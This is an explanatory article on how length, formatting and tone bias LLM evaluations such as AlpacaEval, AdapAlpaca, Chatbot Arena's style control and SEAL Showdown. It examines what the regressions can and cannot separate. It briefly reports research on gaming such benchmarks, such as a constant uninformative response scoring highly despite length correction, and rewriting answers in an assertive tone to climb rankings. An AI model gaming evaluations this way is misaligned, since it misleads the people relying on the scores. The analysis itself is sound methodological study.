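Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of the gain from DPO depends on longer answers. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which had lengthened its answers by about 40% to 45%. The win rate of the 70-billion-parameter version rose 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, and that of the 7-billion version rose 4.7 and 3.2. When the win rates are converted to log-odds, which makes such low rates easier to compare, between half and two-thirds of the gain remains at similar length.

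They also had 25 people from the technology industry judge GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three instructions. The third, "Quality Enhancement", was to give a detailed, relevant and logical answer. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Instruction | People, original references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, references of similar length | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
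| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People's judgments of answers of similar length are the better standard for the length-controlled win rate, because it estimates what would happen without a difference in length. By that standard it is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, clearly worse than AdapAlpaca's error of about one point. Hu and colleagues instead cite the gap between the first two columns, as large as 24 points, as evidence that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable. That comparison is unfair because people who see answers of different lengths can respond to length.

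The gap is large even by this standard for other models' concise answers. Llama 3 70B had a corrected win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred its answers to references of similar length only 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5-72B, the figures were 31.0% and 8.6%. This may be partly because AdapAlpaca's shortest length range is so wide that a 30-word answer can be compared with a 180-word reference. But the judge also rated both models' concise answers lower against the short references than against the original, longer ones, so length alone can't explain the result.

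### Where the two methods disagree

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca should disagree most about a model whose longer answers are also better. Under the Quality Enhancement instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, no improvement over its ordinary answers, but its win rate on AdapAlpaca was 57.8%. The length-control regression removes any effect that varies with the length of the model's answers, including the benefit of useful detail. On AdapAlpaca, an answer can still score higher by containing more useful information than another of the same length.

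AdapAlpaca's references can also distort the result, though. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to a word limit that doesn't always suit the question. Its answers of 800 to 1,000 words did worse against the original references than its answers of 600 to 800 words (67.0% against 71.2%). A model that normally writes 900 words is therefore compared with a reference that may be padded.

The methods can also disagree about models that always write long or always write short. The regression can separate the effect of length from everything else only if the same model writes both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Suppose a model's answers are nearly always about 1,000 characters longer than the reference, with a standard deviation of 250. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives about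 4, where tanh is almost exactly 1, so the length term is practically the same for every prompt. The regression then can't separate the length term from the model term, and the penalty on φ shifts the effect towards the model term. A consistently wordy model could therefore keep much of its advantage, whereas AdapAlpaca would compare its answers with longer ones.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran AlpacaEval's prompts with newer models and judges. All three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, by raw win rate. Ayyagari then adjusted for length in two ways, first with a logistic regression and then by keeping only prompts where a model's answer was within 25% of the reference's length. After these adjustments, the order of the two models depended on the judge and the method. With the second method, two of the judges, Gemini 2.5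 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred Opus.

### What the correction leaves in

The corrected score still reflects the preferences of one judge, though this may affect the overall ranking less than expected. Dubois and colleagues got the same ranking of five models from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. In Ayyagari's test of ten models, any two of the three newer judges disagreed on the order of only one to three of the 45 pairs, using raw win rates. But judges can agree because they share a bias. Depending on the judge, two to four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in Ayyagari's test were also too small to be reliable with 805 prompts.

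Length is the only feature the regression adjusts for, so formatting, tone and confident language can still affect the score. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could adjust for other features in the same way, and Arena later added several to its own. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a model giving the same uninformative response to every prompt can score highly despite the length correction.

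The formula also assumes that length affects the judge in the same way on every prompt, because each model has a single φ. But an extra paragraph may help someone planning a trip and only annoy someone who asked when something happened. If the judge rewards length on the first prompt and not on the second, the average correction will be too small for the first and too large for the second. The tanh curve also levels off but never turns down, so it can't represent a judge who likes some extra detail but dislikes a lot of it.

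### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval no longer ranks the best models. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard file dates from December 27, 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. OpenAI shut off access to the default judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, on March 26, 2026, according to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The reference answers still exist, but a new model can't get a score from the original judge through OpenAI's API.

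Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods, often on small open models. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates for a variant of DPO, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 alongside two other tests with LLM judges. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the length-controlled score but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, and reports that this change made the evaluation more reliable and cut its cost by about 90%.

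Other papers use only part of AlpacaEval. *SLDR* (2026) takes 104 of the prompts and has GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 10 on criteria that include level of detail. This rating uses no reference answer and does not correct for length. Two papers that report an AlpacaEval result may therefore have measured different things. Even length-controlled win rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge and reference answers.

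## Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, so its ranking doesn't depend on one model's judgments. But people also like long answers, and in August 2024, five months after AlpacaEval adopted its length correction, LMSYS applied the same idea to Arena's votes. It did so because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with some of the strongest models available, while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. *Style control* adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry regression to estimate the models' scores with style held fixed.

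### The regression

In Arena's plain ranking, the log-odds that the model on the left of the screen wins are just the difference between two scores. Style control adds four terms:

log-odds(left wins) = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

Each β is a model's strength. The first style term compares the lengths of the two answers in tokens. The other three compare how often the answers use elements of Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites turn into headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, A is the amount in the left answer and B the amount in the right one:

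style difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length because 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520. The formula gives these pairs normalized differences of 0.33 and 0.02. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33, and one ten times as long gets 0.82.

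This is a close relative of the two earlier corrections. With a little algebra,

(A − B) / (A + B) = tanh(½ ln(A/B))

Stiennon and colleagues used the logarithm of the length ratio in their study of summaries, and AlpacaEval uses the tanh of the length difference. Arena's formula depends only on the ratio of the lengths, like the one in the summary study, and levels off when one answer is far longer, like AlpacaEval's.

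The formula works less well for formatting. As written, it gives the maximum difference, 1, whenever one response has bold text and the other has none, whether there is one bold phrase or thirty.

LMSYS then normalizes the differences, so each coefficient γ shows the effect of a difference of one standard deviation. The regression finds the values of β and γ that make the recorded votes most probable. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values. These predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

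The regression estimates the length coefficient from battles in which the same two models meet many times. Each model sometimes writes an unusually long answer, and the coefficient measures how much the results shift when that happens. A constant difference in length between two models can't determine the coefficient, because the models' scores can account for it. All models share one coefficient, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. On Arena, votes on other models therefore help to estimate the effect of length, and the correction applies even to a model that always writes long answers. This works well only if voters reward length about equally whichever model wrote the answer.

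### How much length and formatting are worth

The table converts the 2024 coefficients into win probabilities. Each is the chance that a model beats an equally strong one when its answer has one standard deviation more of one style feature and the two answers are otherwise the same in style.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning | Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
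| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

For length, the odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, a 56.2% chance. Multiplying 0.249 by 174 gives the 43 points. The extra length needed for this advantage depends on how widely lengths vary in the votes. If the standard deviation of the length difference were one third, the answer would have to be twice as long as its rival.

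A 43-point advantage has little effect on any one vote but can change the order of a leaderboard. Suppose a model leads another by 30 points in the plain ranking, and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer. With length held fixed, it trails by about 13 points and should win 48% of the time.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and formatting was secondary. It also fitted the regression with only some of the style terms, and the results show how closely length and formatting are connected.

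| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Removing the length term more than triples the coefficient for lists. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the list coefficient then includes much of the effect of length. Removing the formatting terms instead raises the length coefficient by only 7%. Zhang and colleagues counted lists and bold text in Arena votes and found both more common in preferred answers, but much of that difference may have come from length.

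Arena voters also seem to favor formatting far less than LLM judges do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version of an answer with bold text over the same answer without it 89.5% of the time. Arena's coefficient of 0.019 is for a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a coefficient that small is hard to reconcile with such a strong preference.

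### Which models moved

Models in Chatbot Arena can share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Five models shared sixth place in the August 2024 ranking without style control, but ranged from fourth to eighteenth with it.

| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
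| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Small models fell the most in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini had ranked just below the larger GPT-4o (May version) and ended up nine places below it. The gap between Grok-2 and Grok-2-mini grew from four places to thirteen. One would expect a company's larger model to be clearly better, so these changes make the corrected ranking more believable, though they don't prove it right. Style did not explain everything, since the top model kept its place under every version of the correction.

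The separate effects of length and formatting on rank don't add up to their combined effect. Claude 3 Opus rises to 14th when the regression includes only length, to 8th when it includes only formatting, and to 10th with both. The formatting-only version probably overcorrects because it attributes the effect of length to lists and bold text, so a model that formats little gains more than it should. GPT-4o-mini falls to 8th with length alone but to 11th with both, even though the three formatting coefficients are small. They sum to 0.074, or 13 points, for a model that is one standard deviation above its rivals in lists, headers and bold text. Where many models have nearly the same score, 13 points can move a model several places.

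LMSYS ran the same comparison on its Hard Prompts category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd place to a tie for 1st, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, but only to 7th when LMSYS controlled for length or formatting alone.

The pattern held for Claude nearly a year later. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's rankings from June 12, 2025, lists plain and style-controlled ranks for about 200 models. All ten Anthropic models rank 6 to 28 places higher with style control. One model from xAI, the company behind Grok, drops from 12th to 44th. Ranks exaggerate some of these changes because scores in the middle of such a long list are close together.

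The corrected ranking is still based on observed votes, as LMSYS acknowledges. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effect of the better reasoning from the effect of the length.

### Emojis and tone

By early 2025, models on Arena had become noticeably more expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) therefore added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of the conversation into one of five tones. It was told to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself and to ignore the subject and the user's messages. "Neutral" meant calm, factual and straightforward, and "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful.

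| Feature | All style terms | Only emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length was still by far the most important feature, adding 41 points per standard deviation, compared with 43 the year before. Voters favored cheerful answers a little and marked down neutral ones. Leaving length and formatting out of the regression makes the coefficient for a very positive tone about 50% larger, which suggests that cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

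Emojis made almost no difference. Models that sound enthusiastic probably use more emojis, so the tone terms may capture some of the emojis' effect. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that developers add emojis because voters reward the emojis themselves.

LMArena also published how often each tone beat each of the others. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the row's tone won against the column's tone.

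| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 64.8 | 54.0 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Negative | 35.2 | – | 36.1 | 29.3 | 21.7 |
| Neutral | 46.0 | 63.9 | – | 41.4 | 36.3 |
| Positive | 59.7 | 70.7 | 58.6 | – | 45.0 |
| Very positive | 57.0 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, a gap of about 98 Elo-style points. This raw win rate does not account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also the more cheerful ones, they would have won many of these comparisons in any tone. The small coefficients in the regression suggest that much of the gap comes from differences in models and answer length.

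Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Arena suggests that some users ask for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the model that complies. It also suggests that neutral answers did poorly because voters find a purely factual tone disengaged or unhelpful.

Tone is also harder to separate from content than bold text is. LMArena's example of a very negative answer responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model curtly but correctly says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a riddle about how many sisters a girl has. The model scolds the user for an unnecessary detail, then answers seven when the correct answer is one. A voter who rejects that answer may be objecting to the tone, the wrong number or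 both.

When style control also accounted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. LMArena planned to offer this version of style control in every category. But the dataset it released in July 2025 lists only token and Markdown counts as style-control data, so the standard version probably still left out tone.

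### A second set of voters

Visitors to Arena choose to spend time comparing models, so their tastes might be unusual. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) provides a check by using votes from a different group. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application where registered users can talk to many models. The application occasionally invites a user to compare the current model's next answer with another model's. Users can decline before seeing either answer, and they learn which model wrote which only after voting.

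The comparisons therefore occur during ordinary conversations. About 60% of participants took part in three or fewer comparisons, and users with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. Only 12.4% of prompts were about coding. However, the participants were not typical of the public, since 88.6% had been to college and their median age was 31.

They had a similar preference for length. The answer on the left won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. A difference of 2,000 tokens is very large, roughly 1,500 English words. These are again raw figures, and some of the longer answers surely won because they came from better models.

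Scale AI's regression resembles Arena's but has different style terms. It includes the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, without dividing each difference by the sum of the two answers' values. It also has a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation. All three style features had positive coefficients, so users tended to prefer answers that were longer, had more Markdown and took longer to load.

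Scale AI suggests that longer delays may be linked to higher user preference because users take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but adds that the cause could be a factor missing from the regression. For example, slow models might give better answers. The table shows how the ranking changes with each control.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
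|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, while the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third. Controlling for length on Arena also changed the order near the top and moved wordy models down.

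Formatting affected the ranking of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Scale AI used the models' raw output, and o3 often didn't format its answers in Markdown, so users saw plain text. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Adding controls for length and loading time moved it back to ninth.

Loading time is the most doubtful of the three. The thinking versions of Claude do extra computation before they answer, which makes them slower. Scale AI found that the extra computation helped on harder prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall ranking much. If better reasoning takes longer, controlling for loading time can remove some of its benefit.

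Scale AI also tries to make its ranking harder to train for. It doesn't share the votes with outside parties and promises not to give them similar data from the previous 60 days. Arena, by contrast, shares part of its data with developers.

### How Arena's default changed

Style control began as an optional view. In May 2025, when LMArena announced $100 million in funding and a redesigned site, it presented style control as one of several features. Cherry Studio's automated copy of the leaderboard from June still lists the rank without style control before the style-controlled rank, but this is only weak evidence of what visitors to the site saw first.

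Arena probably made style control the default before July 2025. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged all changes to its ranking methods since that month, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry for the switch. Style control was evidently the default for at least one leaderboard by August 2025, when Arena turned it off there.

Arena opened its leaderboard for models that search the web on August 6. On August 26, it returned that leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, without style control. It had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and wanted to study the difference first. A style correction fitted to one kind of task may therefore not suit another.

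Arena's text rankings kept style control. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, labels the style-controlled text table of October 2026 as Arena's default view. A public exchange earlier that year also suggests that style control was the default. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti complained that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's site but missing from the downloadable style-controlled table. Arena's reply treated this as a failure to update the table, not as a difference between two rankings.

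Other changes affect which votes count and how much. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two of its filters. One removes some of the votes on very common prompts, about 10% of all votes, and the other drops conversations in which the user tried to identify a model. Arena also revised how it gives extra weight to rare matches, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

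Arena added two more terms to the regression on May 12, 2026. Two months earlier, it had started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. When it began counting these votes, it found that voters favored the answer on the left and favored models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The new terms, one for each bias, keep these effects out of the model scores. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model.

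The second bias had shown up in earlier data. Since the 2025 redesign, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both see the previous winner's answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, though the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved in later rounds, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed. Models may be better at continuing text that resembles their own, so such an advantage need not come from the voters.

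These two terms are easier to justify than the style terms. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so removing that advantage can't remove any quality. Removing the advantage of length might, because the extra text can make an answer better.

LMArena has also published the code behind its leaderboards, with an example of the style-controlled version, and in July 2025 it released 140,000 conversations. Outsiders can use the code and data to add or remove style terms and see how the ranking changes.

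In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. It goes beyond votes, using signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These signals need corrections too. The steerability score, for example, originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. This gave a model more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and none if it made no mistakes. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn of the conversation.

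For text, the choice of default still matters a lot because the leading models score so closely. In the style-controlled ranking of October 22, 2026, 27 points separated first-place Gemini 4 Argon from sixteenth-place Gemini 3.7 Flash. In mid-2025, LMArena described its style coefficients as fairly stable. If length is still worth about as much as it was then, a model could make up those 27 points in the plain ranking by writing answers two-thirds of a standard deviation longer.

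## What a style-controlled score measures

Style control takes the advantage of longer answers back out of a model's score, and it is tempting to read what remains as the quality of the content, often called *substance*. The argument for this reading has three premises:

1. Style affects votes.
2. Style is not part of quality.
3. The regression separates the effect of style from everything else.

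If all three were true, a controlled score would measure quality, at least as voters see it. The first is true of length, but less clearly true of formatting. The other two are often false, and we can't tell from the votes when they are.

### Style and votes

Voters could favor long, formatted answers only because better answers tend to be long and well organized. Testing whether style itself changes votes requires experiments that vary it deliberately. Such experiments give fairly strong evidence that length affects people's judgments. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study mostly stopped preferring the better document once the weaker one was longer, and Steyvers and colleagues raised people's trust in unchanged answers by lengthening the explanations.

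There is less experimental evidence about formatting, at least for human raters. *Judging the Judges* compared Markdown answers with plain prose that had the same content. On 30 such pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human choices, annotators with no preference could easily reach 57% by chance.

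In ordinary votes, formatting is correlated with winning. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. When users voted after a single prompt, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning, with length and other features held constant. When users continued the conversation before voting, the increase was 3.1%. Formatting may matter less once voters have more to judge by, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

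### When style carries quality

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.6 in log-odds, so it wins 64.6% of their comparisons. The regression attributes 0.2 of this lead to A's longer answers. Style control removes that part, which leaves a lead of 0.4 and a predicted win rate of 59.9%.

If the extra length is padding, 0.4 is the right measure of A's advantage in quality. Length is then a *confounder*, something other than quality that differs between the models and also affects the votes. If the extra length is useful, such as steps that let a reader check a calculation, the right measure is 0.6. Length is then a *mediator*, one of the ways A's quality affects the votes, and removing its effect also removes some of A's advantage in quality from the score.

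The same votes could mean that people prefer longer answers for their length or that the extra words make the answers better. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it uses only the models' names, the style measurements and the winners. LMSYS acknowledges in its account of the method that what counts as a confounder "is to some extent up to our interpretation".

The choice can change a ranking. Suppose a third model, C, leads B by 0.5 with answers as long as B's. A then ranks above C in the plain ranking and below it in the controlled one. The plain order is right only if more than half of the 0.2 reflects useful content.

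Formatting can also be part of an answer's quality. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for requests for advice and 26.7% higher odds for explanations, but 11.8% lower odds for translations. Translations rarely need bold text, so this suggests that voters reward formatting partly because it is useful. The evidence is rough, because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and the estimate for translations could be due to chance.

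In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that tables helped responses most in Arena votes when people wanted information or practical guidance, and did little or even hurt in writing tasks. Caoui also warns that the estimated preference for length probably includes a preference for completeness, and therefore treats growing length as style in one version of the analysis and as a gain in intelligence in another.

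Loading time, which Scale AI treats as a style feature, is another possible mediator, since slower models may have done more useful computation.

### What the regression can separate

Even if all extra length were padding, the regression would still have to estimate its effect on votes. It can't do this when the difference in length is constant, because any split of A's lead between strength and length would predict the same votes.

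The regression needs A's length advantage to vary from prompt to prompt:

| A's extra length | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0.4 |
| 100 words | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| 200 words | 69.0% | 0.8 |

Each additional 100 words now goes with a rise of 0.2, and A still leads by 0.4 when the lengths are equal. The regression estimates these two numbers.

The table shows only correlations with length, though. Model A may write 200 extra words on exactly the prompts where it has more useful information to give. Its win rate then rises because the answers are better, but the regression attributes the increase to length.

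Including a term for each model partly solves this problem by accounting for stronger models that also tend to write or format more. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues added these terms, and 11.0% higher odds after. Liu (2026) found a similar drop in 140,000 Arena battles by looking only at those between models whose win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count was 0.14 in these close battles, compared with 0.58 in mismatched ones.

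Style still predicted the winner of close battles slightly better than the models' overall win rates did (58.5% versus 53%, where 50% is guessing). Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, but this doesn't follow. Two models that are equally good on average can write answers of very different quality to the same prompt, and the better answer may also be longer or better organized. Model terms can't account for such differences between individual answers.

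#### Features the regression leaves out

The effect of a feature missing from the regression can end up in both the length coefficient and the models' scores. Suppose voters ignore length and reward only correct reasoning steps, each of which adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning a vote. Suppose also that, within any one model's answers, 100 extra words tend to contain two more correct steps. Because the regression includes words but not steps, it estimates that 100 extra words add 0.2 to the log-odds.

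Suppose model A's answers average 100 words more than model B's and contain three more correct steps. A's true advantage is 0.3, but the regression assigns 0.2 of it to length and only 0.1 to A's strength. Style control then removes two-thirds of an advantage that came from better reasoning.

The same arithmetic applies to a feature that wins votes without improving the answer. If the three extra items are compliments to the user, A should have no advantage, but it still has an advantage of 0.1 after style control.

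In the Compar:IA votes, the estimated effect of bold text depends on which other features are in the regression. With model terms but no other style features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% with the other formatting features included, and to 11.0% with length and language features added, on a slightly smaller set of votes. Vocabulary variety, one of the added features, had a larger effect (16.8%) than bold text. It could be a matter of style, or could come from the specific terms that a good answer needs.

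A single coefficient for length can also misstate how much length matters for particular answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Expanding a fragment into a full answer evidently helps more than adding to an answer that is already long.

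LMSYS called its analysis "still observational" because hidden factors may remain. LMArena repeated the warning in 2025 when it added tone to the style controls, since positive answers may also be better ones. Collecting more votes in the same way makes the estimates more precise but doesn't solve this problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about model judges, whose biases come from the judges themselves and don't shrink as the sample grows.

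#### Checking against other tests

A style-controlled ranking can look more believable than an uncontrolled one. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. This would reassure readers who expected GPT-5.3 to be the better model, but their expectation doesn't come from the votes.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with tests that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across 38 models, its correlation with the plain ranking was 0.717. It fell to 0.703 when they controlled for formatting and to 0.635 when they also controlled for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks they tried, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The index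 comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models with the most striking changes. Benchmarks of knowledge and coding are an imperfect standard for judging everyday answers, but these results don't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to capability.

### Differences between users

The regression also assumes that all voters have the same preference for length. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well one overall ranking represents individual users. They selected the 115 users with at least 25 votes in an early Arena dataset of 13,383 users and 20 models. They ranked the models for each user in two ways and compared the results with the overall ranking.

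With Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. With Bradley-Terry scores it was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between them reflects how they were calculated, not people's tastes. The users averaged 59 prompts each, or about six comparisons per model. If they all had identical tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, each user's estimate for a model would still have a standard error of about 0.9, and the user's scores would correlate only about 0.6 with the true ones. For a user with 30 votes, the correlation would be about 0.5. The correlation of 0.43 is therefore not far from what chance alone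 could produce among users with identical tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but not whether they were lower than identical tastes would give.

The researchers also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. The predictions' error was 35% smaller than that of the average ranking for Elo ratings, and 12% smaller for Bradley-Terry scores. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen their prediction models by how well the models did on those same users. The predictions also used the style of the prompts rather than the answers, so the study doesn't show how much users differ in their taste for long or formatted answers.

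Caoui estimated more directly how much users' tastes vary. Across users, the taste for an answer one standard deviation longer had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.10. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Caoui's model assumes, about a quarter of users prefer shorter answers. Users largely agreed on the value of a capable model and differed more over formatting, readability and tone. The exact spread is uncertain because the full dataset has only about 1.5 votes per identified user or session, too few to estimate most people's tastes.

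If tastes vary this much, a shared coefficient corrects some votes in the wrong direction. A user who dislikes long answers has already marked down a wordy model for its length. Holding length fixed for that user should raise the model's score, but the shared coefficient lowers it.

Users' preferences may also differ by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* found that Arena votes agree much more within language groups than across them, so part of what looks like noise in the overall ranking is disagreement between groups.

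When each user votes only occasionally, the votes can't show how strong such disagreements are. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, every user may lean slightly towards A, or 60% of users may always prefer A and the rest always B. Telling these cases apart requires the same users to compare the models repeatedly on the same kind of task. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), Arena's data from January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user on average.

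### Better designs

A leaderboard could learn more by changing the answers than by adding terms to the regression.

One way to test the effect of style is to rewrite the same content in several styles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) rewrote MT-Bench answers to see whether a model could climb a leaderboard just by sounding more assertive. The rewriting shifted the ranking when two LLM judges compared answers in pairs, which the paper takes as a sign that developers could game such leaderboards through tone. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both models' answers in a common style, which reduced but didn't eliminate LLM judges' preference for their own answers.

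A rewrite changes more than the intended feature. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, deals with this through the same double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for jargon and flattery. Its estimates differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite. Even with this method, shortening a 900-word answer to 300 words may still remove something useful.

A program can strip formatting cleanly from an answer, so an arena could randomly show each answer either formatted or plain. The two groups of answers would be equally good on average, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such a trial. They also suggest testing whether removing formatting matters more after one prompt than after several, as it should if formatting mainly helps voters find their way around an unfamiliar answer.

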